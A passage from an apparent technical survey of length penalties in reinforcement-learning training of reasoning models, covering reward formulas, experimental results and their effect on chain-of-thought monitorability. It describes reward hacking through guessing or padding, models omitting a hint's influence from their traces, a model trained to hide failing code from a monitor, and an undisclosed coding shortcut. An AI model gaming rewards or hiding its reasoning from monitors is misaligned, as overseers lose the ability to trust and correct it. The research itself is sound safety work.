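|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

On GSM8K, the policy used 49 fewer tokens, which raised the reward by about 0.25, and lost 18 points of accuracy, which lowered it by 0.18, so the reward rose overall. On MultiArith, both accuracy and reward fell. The policy had probably learned to be brief in general, and did so even on problems where brevity lowered the reward.

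A penalty of 0.005 per token comes to 0.39 over 78 tokens, more than a third of the reward for a right answer. Xie and colleagues also trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning, and it solved 21.2% of GSM8K. Its average reward would be about 0.21, minus the penalty for the few tokens of the answer itself. It would therefore score higher than the original model, which solved more than half the problems.

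Penalizing length only in correct answers would have reversed the ranking of the two models on GSM8K. If correct answers are about as long as incorrect ones, the average reward would be roughly accuracy times $(1 - \lambda\ell)$, which is 0.33 for the original model and 0.30 for the shortened one.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a single length penalty for all prompts fails because it treats good and bad traces of the same length alike. Its model predicts a shopper's next search from recent browsing and purchases. A short trace may mean that the shopper's intent was obvious, or that the policy guessed a popular search without using that history. A long trace may be repetitive, or it may contain an inference that connects two product categories.

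The RecGPT team compared several rewards from the same starting policy. They scored each output's quality by its agreement with the shopper's real search, its support in the shopper's behavior, and a judge model's verdict. Training on quality alone raised the score from 65.5% to 73.2% and lengthened the median trace from 52 to 62 tokens. When they added a fixed length penalty, quality was at first 72.8% with a median trace of 6 tokens. By the end of that run, only 0.2% of responses contained any visible reasoning, quality had fallen to 64.8%, and 10.5% of outputs were invalid, compared with 3.6% after training on quality alone.

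The shortened policy still wrote convincing searches. The judge scored their wording at 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the policy trained on quality alone. But it scored their grounding in the shopper's behavior at 0.39, while the quality-only policy scored 0.76. A quality measure based mainly on wording would have missed the poor grounding.

The next version penalized only outputs that passed a quality test, and only for tokens above a fixed budget. Quality recovered to 74.0%, with a median length of 42 tokens. The report attributes the recovery to the quality test, but the budget was added in the same version and also removed the pressure to cut traces that were already short, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

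### Hard and soft limits

Truncation stops generation at a limit of $L$ tokens, and a response without an answer by then earns nothing:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\ell \le L]$$

Under a hard limit of $L$ tokens, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns no more than one of 3,000 if both fit, so a policy whose answers already fit gains nothing by shortening them. Training also takes less compute because no rollout runs past $L$. The policy can still exploit the limit by guessing. On a problem that needs more than $L$ tokens, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than sound reasoning that the limit cuts off.

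Punishing overlong responses more heavily than wrong ones makes this worse. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an overlong one, because about 10% of their model's outputs ran on with excessive repetition. They found that this could give wrong answers positive advantages. In a group of six wrong answers and two overlong ones, the mean reward is −0.25 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about 0.58, so training makes the wrong answers more likely. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues clip the advantages so that a wrong answer never gets a positive one and a right answer never gets a negative one.

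*DAPO* softens the limit with a penalty that grows over the last stretch before it:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - \ell}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < \ell \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & \ell > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The limit $L_{\max}$ was 20,480 tokens and the stretch $L_{\text{cache}}$ was 4,096, so the penalty started at 16,384 tokens and reached −0.5 at 18,432. The correctness reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With the penalty included, a right answer scored at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so a wrong answer could not outscore a right one by being short.

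This penalty is zero for the first 16,384 tokens, so it doesn't discourage padding below that point. Past it, the policy again has an incentive to guess. Right and wrong answers differ by 2 points and the penalty at 18,432 tokens is 0.5 points, so continuing from 16,384 to 18,432 tokens increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 25 percentage points.

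The soft penalty was meant to stabilize training rather than to make responses concise, and it seems to have helped. In a series of changes to GRPO on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, excluding truncated rollouts from the loss raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%, and adding the soft penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. The changes were cumulative, so the gains might differ in another order. In principle, a policy can exploit the exclusion of truncated rollouts, because a wrong answer gets a negative update while an overlong response gets none. A policy that is about to fail therefore does better by running past the limit.

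### A requested number of tokens

L1, a method that Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in 2025, puts a token budget in the prompt and trains the policy to follow it. This lets the user set the length for each request. A simple reward for keeping to a budget of $n$ tokens charges for any distance from it:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

If the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens of distance from the budget, a policy that solves a problem in 1,000 tokens with a budget of 3,000 loses 0.2, which it can recover by adding 2,000 tokens of any text. The RecGPT report objects to exact targets because a policy can fill the budget with repetition. Replacing the distance with $\max(0, \ell - n)$ penalizes only tokens above the budget and removes the reward for padding. A budget too small for the problem still encourages guessing.

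### Comparison with other correct rollouts

A relative penalty compares each correct response with other correct responses to the same prompt. In RLOO-LP, a method by Arora and Zanette, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu_x}{s_x}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct answer of average length loses half of $\alpha$, and no correct answer loses more than $\alpha$, so a wrong answer never earns as much as a right one if $\alpha$ is below 1. A problem with 10,000-token solutions is not penalized more heavily than one with 500-token solutions.

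The weakness of this formula is that the average falls as the policy writes less. Responses above the new average then lose reward, so the pressure to shorten has no natural stopping point. The formula also gives the same reward to an efficient solution and to one of the same length that skipped a check and happened to be right.

DRPO, another method in the comparison by Nohara and colleagues, leaves the reward unchanged and gives each correct response a weight of $\exp\left((1 - \ell/C)/\lambda\right)$, where $\ell$ is the response's length and $C$ is the maximum length. The weights are relative only to other correct responses, so even a long correct response keeps a positive learning signal. A smaller $\lambda$ favors short responses more strongly. If $C$ is 16,000, a 4,000-token response counts 2.7 times as much as a 12,000-token one when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and 148 times as much when $\lambda$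 is 0.1.

Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, tried to design a relative penalty that could not reward lost accuracy. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to do latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its internal state back in as input instead of writing words, and a small classifier decides when to stop. They took the length reward from *Kimi k1.5*, applied it only to correct rollouts and centered it on zero:

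$$R_{\text{length},i} = -\lambda\,\frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

The mean, maximum and minimum are over the correct rollouts in the group. The penalty terms always sum to zero, so only better accuracy can raise a group's total reward. But Ning and colleagues found that the penalty could still reduce accuracy as it shortened the reasoning.

With a centered length penalty, the policy can drift toward shorter reasoning even though no group's average reward rises. One explanation is that GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group mean, so when every rollout is correct, centered and uncentered penalties produce the same advantages.

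Ning and colleagues then applied the penalty only when the whole group was correct, and reversed its sign in other groups so that longer correct rollouts earned more. On an enlarged version of GSM8K, one model went from 8.0 reasoning tokens to 3.8 while its accuracy stayed at about 50%. A second model went from 10.3 tokens to 3.9 and lost 3.3 points of accuracy. The coefficient on the penalty was 0.0001, so the penalty could hardly have mattered unless normalization enlarged it, as the cancellation of weights in uniform groups predicts. However, the paper reports no run without the penalty.

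### Penalties scaled by difficulty

ALP, a method by Xiang and colleagues, charges more per token on problems that the policy usually solves:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\,\ell\,\max\left(p_x, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

Here $p_x$ is the share of correct rollouts for the prompt and $G$ is the group size. The penalty per token is 15 times as large when 15 of 16 rollouts are correct as when only one is. The group's average reward is about $p_x(1 - \beta\bar{\ell})$, which rises with accuracy as long as the full penalty for an average response, $\beta\bar{\ell}$, is below 1. Under that condition, a policy that fails on purpose lowers its penalty but also lowers its average reward.

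ALP uses accuracy to measure how little reasoning a problem needs, but a policy may solve a problem 95% of the time because it checks its work at length. ALP then penalizes the checking at nearly the full rate. If shorter responses lower accuracy on that problem, the penalty weakens, which partly corrects the error, but only after accuracy has started to fall. ALP also penalizes the length of wrong answers, so the shortest wrong answer gets a higher reward than longer ones.

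The penalty of Tan and colleagues combines relative length with difficulty. A correct rollout receives

$$R_{\text{length},i} = -\alpha\left(1 - e^{-\alpha k}\right)\frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{s}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct rollouts and $\bar{\ell}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of their lengths. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.2$ and groups of eight, a correct rollout one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.16 if all eight are right and 0.07 if only two are. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote 39% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 69.3% to 71.1%. Plain GRPO reached 71.3% with only 4% fewer tokens. The method also reduces the credit for tokens that follow the first correct answer in a trace, so the penalty can't take all the credit for the shorter responses.

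The RecGPT experiments isolate the effect of difficulty better. One version replaced the fixed budget with a separate budget for each prompt,

$$B_x = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{quantile}_\rho\{\ell_i : i \in S_x\},\ B_{\min},\ B_{\max}\right)$$

where $S_x$ contains the rollouts that passed the quality test and the quantile is a low one. Easy prompts tend to have several short acceptable rollouts and so get small budgets. If fewer than two rollouts qualify, the penalty does not apply. The median trace fell from 42 tokens to 24, and quality rose from 74.0% to 75.2%. The budget depends on what the policy currently writes, so it can ratchet downward during training, and the minimum $B_{\min}$ guards against that.

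### Answers that are too short or too long

Under-thinking means stopping before the reasoning has settled on an answer. Nohara and colleagues looked for the length at which it begins by training many policies with RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO at different strengths. They tested all three methods on a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and ALP alone on two Qwen3 models. In most settings, accuracy rose with average length, reached a peak, and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best ALP run with Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5%. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, since its run without a penalty matched or slightly beat its best penalized run.

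To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues sampled several responses per problem and recorded the most common answer. In three of the four settings they examined most closely, short responses to the same problem gave many different answers, and the most common one was often wrong. They describe the policies that produced these responses as not yet having converged on an answer, which fits the definition of under-thinking.

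Long responses also varied in their answers. Their most common answer was right more often than at any shorter length, but more of the individual responses differed from it. For example, if 9 of 16 responses give the right answer and the other 7 give assorted wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but a randomly chosen response is right only 56% of the time.

The best reasoning length therefore depends on how the developer will use the model. It is longer when the developer takes a majority vote over many responses than when they sample only one. A length penalty that looks harmless, or even helpful, when measured on single responses may lower accuracy under majority voting.

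RLOO-LP, DRPO and ALP gave broadly similar curves, so the strength of the penalty mattered more than its formula. However, all three give accuracy some protection, because RLOO-LP and DRPO penalize length only in correct responses and ALP penalizes it less on hard problems. A plain per-token penalty lacks these protections, so it may not give a similar curve.

### The dispute over the cause of lost accuracy

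*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, October 2025), which shares some authors with the later *GDPO*, argued that developers had been blaming length penalties for faults in the training algorithm. It used plain truncation at 4,000 tokens and changed GRPO to divide advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. With the reward unchanged, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME 2024 by about 3 points at a similar length.

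They also relaxed GRPO's clipping for tokens whose probability was rising. Only about 1% of tokens were clipped, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Clipping them narrowed the range of solutions that the policy tried.

Last, they filtered out groups in which every rollout earned the same reward. Early in training, all 16 rollouts earned zero reward on nearly half the prompts, mostly because they all ran past the length limit. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of prompts. Without the filter, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues say the policy overfitted to easy prompts. That explanation is doubtful, because under truncation, groups in which every rollout is correct have advantages of zero. The filter more likely helped by filling each batch with prompts that affected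 the update.

The full recipe cut average length by 77% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 69% for the larger one, and accuracy rose on all five mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4% for the smaller model and from 55.4% to 55.6% for the larger. Liu and colleagues also combined the recipe with other penalties, including L1-Max, a version of L1 that treats the budget as a maximum. These penalties moved the results along the same trade-off between accuracy and length, and none improved on it.

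These figures compare each trained model with the model before training, so gains from training on correctness could hide a loss from the length penalty. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, plain GRPO raised the smaller model's score on the same test from 30.2% to 33.5%. The recipe also lowered the accuracy of Nemotron-8B, a stronger starting model, which wrote about 55% fewer tokens but fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues attribute this loss to the quality of the public training data. They recovered it by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model, which still reduced length by 46%.

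*Think Dense, Not Long*, from February 2026, blames the reward instead. Besides the lowered baseline in mixed groups, it objects that a fixed charge per token is too harsh on hard problems, which need long solutions, and too lenient on easy ones. Its remedy computes a separate length advantage among the $n$ correct rollouts and scales it by the share of the group that is correct:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta\,\frac{n}{G}\left(s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_j\right), \qquad s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}\right)$$

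The sum, mean and standard deviation cover correct rollouts only, and wrong rollouts get no length advantage. The paper trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 2,470 competition problems, with these results:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Correctness only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
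| Linear penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Truncation at 4K tokens | 83.2% | 1,138 | 25.2% | 8,879 |
| Separate length advantage | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The new method clearly beats the linear penalty, but the results in the table contradict part of the explanation. The linear penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easy test, where it removed three quarters of the tokens and accuracy was 9 points lower than with training on correctness alone. On AIME, accuracy was 1.7 points lower. If a fixed penalty were too lenient on easy problems and too harsh on hard ones, the larger drop should have been on AIME. The cancellation of weights in groups with only right answers fits the results better, because those groups come from easy problems.

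The experiment changed the training algorithm as well as the reward. The linear penalty run used standard GRPO, while the new method and the correctness-only run used an estimator that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Part of the new method's advantage could therefore come from avoiding the normalization fault that *DLER* describes.

The other experiments suggest that the algorithm and the reward both contribute to the problem. When *DLER* tested batch normalization, accuracy improved under the same reward, so the algorithm must have caused part of the accuracy loss. The centered penalty of Ning and colleagues also points to the algorithm, because the policy shortened its responses even though this could not raise any group's total reward. In the RecGPT experiments, changing only the reward restored quality, which points to the reward.

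The Llama-3.2-1B collapse on GSM8K is the clearest failure of a reward, since the average reward rose while accuracy fell. The length penalty was too large for such short solutions. The lowered baseline described in *Think Dense, Not Long* does not explain the collapse, because that effect occurs when wrong answers are exempt from the penalty, and here they received it in full.

*DLER* concludes that the choice of penalty matters little, but it bases this mainly on truncation, which gives no reward for a short wrong answer. Liu and colleagues did not test a plain per-token penalty. With the per-token penalty that Xie and colleagues used, a better training algorithm would probably have reached the shorter, less accurate policy sooner.

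## What shorter reasoning traces leave out

Most experiments on length penalties measure accuracy and token counts. But developers also read reasoning traces, or have another model read them, to find out what drove an answer. A length penalty can make traces unreliable for this purpose without lowering accuracy, because the correctness reward favors only text that helps the policy reach the answer. Suppose a policy picks option D because a note in the prompt recommended it. Stating this might take 15 tokens and makes the answer no more likely to be right, so the policy gets slightly more reward by leaving it out.

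### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful if it describes the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Monitorability is less demanding. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will do harm. The monitor is usually another language model, and monitorability depends on both models. For example, a faithful trace in French is unmonitorable if the monitor can't read French. A trace can also omit most of the model's internal computation and still be monitorable if it reveals that the model is about to cheat.

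*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why traces can help a monitor. First, a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. A Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token, so longer chains of reasoning have to pass through the text. Second, models tend to reason in writing even on easier tasks that they could answer without a trace.

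A length penalty should remove steps the policy writes only out of habit more readily than steps it needs, because dropping a needed step lowers the correctness reward. Korbak and colleagues give length penalties as an example of a training objective that might make a model skip important steps in its trace.

### The hint test

Most of the evidence comes from a test that adds a known influence to the prompt. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the trace includes the hint as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces include it.

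Some switches happen by chance, so the test can't show for certain which answers the hint caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It picks the hinted option 85% of the time, compared with 25% when it has no hint and always guesses. The hint caused 94% of the hinted answers (0.80/0.85), but the two observed rates only establish that it caused at least 71% (0.60/0.85). Their scoring method therefore treats a monitor's sensitivity as perfect once it flags 71% of the hinted answers.

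They combine sensitivity with the rate of correct all-clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of clean cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores 0.25. The score does not depend on how common the behavior is, which is useful for studying length penalties because a penalty may also change how often the policy follows hints.

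The hint test mostly measures whether a model habitually admits using a hint. A model can copy a suggested answer with hardly any written reasoning, so the correctness reward does little to keep that admission in the trace.

### Experiments in which traces became less informative

Arora and Zanette ran an early version of this test on two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models with RLOO-LP, a relative length penalty that gives correct answers more reward when they are shorter than other correct answers, and searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". They reported that the penalty reduced faithfulness.

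*Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B trained with calibrated length penalties against a control trained without a penalty. Detection reportedly fell from 69% to 49% on the 14B model and from 60% to 48% on the 4B model.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found a decline in a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it for 200 steps on graduate-level science questions with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. A judge model then rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning that it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output, and for legibility to an unaided human. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings:

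| Test | Before compression | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

A perfectly legible trace with a coverage rating of 3 would score 3.46, so the average GPQA trace ended up about as informative as one that omits a noticeable part of the argument. The loss was largest on the kind of question used in training but also appeared on the other two tests.

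Part of this loss was cheap to reverse. Anwar and colleagues trained the compressed model again, this time with a reward for traces that make the model's own output more predictable:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{\pi}_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is a trace written for prompt $x$, $o_i$ is the output that followed it, $|o_i|$ is the output's length, and $\bar{\pi}_i$ is its average probability over all the traces in the group. If a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A trace that could have led to any of the group's outputs gets a reward of about zero. A constraint keeps the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without it, the model could raise the reward by inventing a private code that links traces to outputs.

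On GPQA-Diamond, this second round of training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24% and kept 73% of the savings. Much of the missing information therefore takes few tokens to express, at least on science questions, and the penalty had removed it along with the padding.

Extra length alone does not bring such information back. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hide failing code from a monitor, which caught 1.4% of the cases. Training with the new reward raised the detection rate to 37.4%. A control model rewarded for each trace token wrote traces of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cases.

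*OwlSight* (2026), a paper on a monitor for reasoning traces, includes a stress test that shortens existing traces without further training of the model. The test cut redundant reasoning and kept the answers and the main logical steps. The monitor's average g-mean² over 11 categories of behavior, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 69.6 to 65.5 for fine-grained labels and from 66.8 to 60.8 for coarse ones. The model's behavior was the same before and after, so the drop came entirely from the missing text. The fine-grained score fell by about 7 points for privacy violations but hardly changed for hallucinations.

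### An experiment in which traces became more faithful

Another experiment from 2026 found that a length penalty made traces more faithful. It trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, in which a correct answer can lose at most a share $\alpha$ of its reward for length. The training did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so $\alpha$ did not cancel out in groups with only correct answers. The most compressed version of Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original. In a check on AIME 2025 with $\alpha$ at 0.4, accuracy held up.

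The experimenters then ran the hint test with several kinds of hint on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. A judge model counted a trace as faithful only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. The increase was roughly proportional to how much the penalty had shortened the model's traces on a separate mathematics test.

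One possible explanation for the increase in faithfulness is that the original model's shorter traces were already more faithful, and the penalty only made short traces more common. To test this, the experimenters measured the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness rate at each trace length, then calculated what its overall rate would be if its traces had the same mix of lengths as the trained model's. Under the strongest penalty, the change in lengths left about 59% of the increase unexplained.

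They also asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant input, wording the question both positively and negatively to offset any tendency to say yes. When the original trace had mentioned the hint, the penalized models were more likely to report using it. This was still true when the traces came from the original model, so the difference was not due only to the content of the penalized models' own traces.

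The experimenters found no convincing cause for the increase in faithfulness. They considered backtracking, measured by how often the model wrote "wait". Among the original model's traces of similar length, those with more backtracking tended to be more faithful. But training with the penalty reduced backtracking on the mathematics problems, and in the hint test the penalized model backtracked about as often as one trained without a penalty. Backtracking therefore can't easily explain the increase.

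### Shortcuts outside mathematics

The same models took more shortcuts on other tasks. In one, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original model went through the text word by word and got the count right 94% of the time. After 100 steps of training with $\alpha$ at 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it checked whole paragraphs at a time and reported no mistakes.

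With 100 attempts per model, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The penalized model chose the quicker method at the start of its trace, so the penalty changed how it planned the task as well as how much it wrote. Asking it to work step by step restored the word-by-word method.

In a coding task, the most compressed model took a shortcut that its trace did not reveal. The task was to turn one method of a class into a standalone function and return the whole file. On two of the problems, the model wrote the new function correctly but often stopped copying the class where the old method had been, leaving out later methods that needed no editing. When the experimenters reordered the class so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully.

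The experimenters regard this as mild laziness, since the model made every change that mattered. However, a user who saved the returned file would lose working code. A judge model reading the traces could not tell that the model would leave methods out, because the model did not mention the decision in them. The experiment that found more faithful traces on the hint test therefore also produced a shortcut that could not be detected by reading the traces.

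Other changes were smaller. On 2,500 requests related to fraud and deception, penalized models refused tersely more often and explained their refusals less often, but their compliance rate changed little. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a judge found no clear difference in hallucinations, confusion, tone or the amount of information in the answers.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict with Arora and Zanette comes from the scoring rule. In a trace, the model might mention the professor's opinion, say that it should think for itself, and then give the professor's answer. A keyword search counts this trace as faithful, but the stricter judge does not. The later experimenters applied both rules to Arora and Zanette's trained models. They reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one model when they counted any mention of the hint, but found that faithfulness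 rose with the penalty when they required the trace to rely on the hint.

Both trends can occur in the same model. Suppose that before training, 50 of 100 switched answers have traces that mention the hint, and 20 of those admit relying on it. If the penalty mainly removes mentions where the model goes on to deny relying on the hint, the counts might become 40 and 30, so fewer traces would mention the hint but more would admit its influence. Which number matters depends on the monitor. After training, a monitor that flags every mention for human review would catch fewer cases, while one that flags only admitted reliance would catch more.

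The faithfulness rate also varied considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The later experimenters had to try several positions to reproduce Arora and Zanette's figures. For their own tests they chose the middle, where the hint changed the most answers. The rate covers only answers that the hint changed, so moving the hint also changes which questions are counted.

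Penalty strength is a less satisfying explanation for the conflict with *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, because faithfulness rose even when Qwen3-4B's output shrank by 85%. Faithfulness must eventually fall as traces get shorter, since an empty trace reveals nothing, and in the hint test it peaked at an intermediate length. Model size can't explain the conflict, because both experiments used Qwen3-4B.

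The decline that Anwar and colleagues measured is compatible with the rise in faithfulness, because their judge checked for missing steps in the argument. A policy can leave out half a derivation and still become more likely to write that it followed a hint.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report a result that favors shorter traces. They trained a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics under three limits on response length and tested it mainly with hints. The average g-mean² was 0.36 at 4,096 tokens, 0.34 at 6,144 and 0.29 at 8,192. Most of the difference came from questions about code, where the score fell from 0.47 to 0.30 as the limit rose. The longer limits gave slightly better task performance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a tight limit produces concise traces, which are easier to monitor than diffuse ones.

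Xiong and colleagues also give a reason to distrust such gains. In their models, monitorability rose along with attention to the prompt from both the trace and the answer, while attention from the answer to the trace tended to fall. A hint is part of the prompt, so a model that refers to its prompt more often may score better on the hint test without relying more on its reasoning. To check, they changed the conclusion of a trace and tested whether the answer changed with it. This measure agreed well with the hint test for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in the length comparison. More frequent references to the prompt could also explain why faithfulness rose under a length penalty, though nobody has tested this.

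*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, predicts that a length penalty can make a trace harder to monitor or leave it readable, depending on whether the reward for the trace conflicts with the reward for the output. The two conflict if no trace that scores well can describe the computation the output requires. In one task, a model tracked a series of coin flips under a length penalty so strict that it resorted to abbreviations, and a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when a clear trace could still score well.

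By this account, a length penalty does little harm while the policy can shorten its traces by cutting padding, but becomes harmful once the trace is too short to state the necessary steps. That length varies by task, which might explain why Anwar and colleagues saw a larger loss on hard science questions than on MMLU-Pro. The framework applies less to hints, because it mainly concerns computation the model must do in the trace, and a hint can change an answer without any written step.

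An experimenter could settle the disagreement by testing the same trained models while varying the hint's position and the scoring rule separately. The models would include a control trained for the same number of steps without a penalty. Scoring with g-mean² would show whether a monitor catches more cases only because it flags more traces. A task that requires written reasoning would show whether the results hold for anything harder than copying a suggested answer.

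### What OpenAI found about trace length

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability on a wider set of tests. Besides hints, these included mathematics problems with a known set of solution methods, where the monitor had to find one of those methods in the trace, and impossible coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. When the same model reasoned for longer, its traces generally became more monitorable. Guan and colleagues changed how long a finished model reasons, whereas Xiong and colleagues' length limits changed how the model was trained, so the two findings need not conflict, although they seem to. We can't infer the effect of training on length from a correlation between length and monitorability in a finished model.

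The OpenAI researchers also tracked average monitorability during two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both and then stayed fairly steady, except for a clear drop midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed the number of reasoning tokens. During the o3 run, scores fell on two hint tests, probably because the model was using fewer tokens on them. Neither run included a comparison of training with and without a length penalty. In principle, Guan and colleagues expect such a penalty to suppress any information that the model does not need for its final answer.

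A third run rewarded a smaller model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, mostly because the model wrote far less. It kept falling after trace length leveled off, and some traces consisted of filler words such as "Weasel". Token counts would have shown only the early part of this decline.

Guan and colleagues point out that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one reasoning briefly, and its traces are more monitorable, but it uses more compute in total. They call the extra compute a monitorability tax. Monitoring also improved when they asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor its new reasoning, which suggests that a developer can later recover some of what a short trace omits.

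The o3 run also exposed a measurement problem. The score on a test for deliberate underperformance fell as the planted influence almost stopped changing the model's behavior, which left mostly noise to measure. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and a filter that makes the estimates more robust to such cases. A study of length penalties needs the same precaution if the penalized policy rarely follows hints.

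In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models have difficulty controlling what their traces reveal, and that they have less control when they reason for longer or have had more post-training. But OpenAI's November paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), finds that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and that stronger base models solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

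Models' growing ability to reason without writing out the steps matters most for length penalties. A correctness reward discourages the policy from dropping a step only while the policy needs to write that step to reach the correct answer. As models need fewer written steps, the same length penalty can remove more of the trace before accuracy falls, so unchanged accuracy becomes weaker evidence that the trace still contains what a monitor needs.

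## Format bonuses: exploitation, and gains that are only formatting

The checker that assigns the correctness reward reads only the final answer, so developers often add a format bonus to ensure that the answer appears where the checker can find it. This bonus can mislead them in two ways. A policy can earn it with a guess in the right format, so the reward can rise while accuracy falls. Training can also raise measured accuracy without improving any answers, because the checker now finds correct answers that it used to miss.

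### What a format check tests

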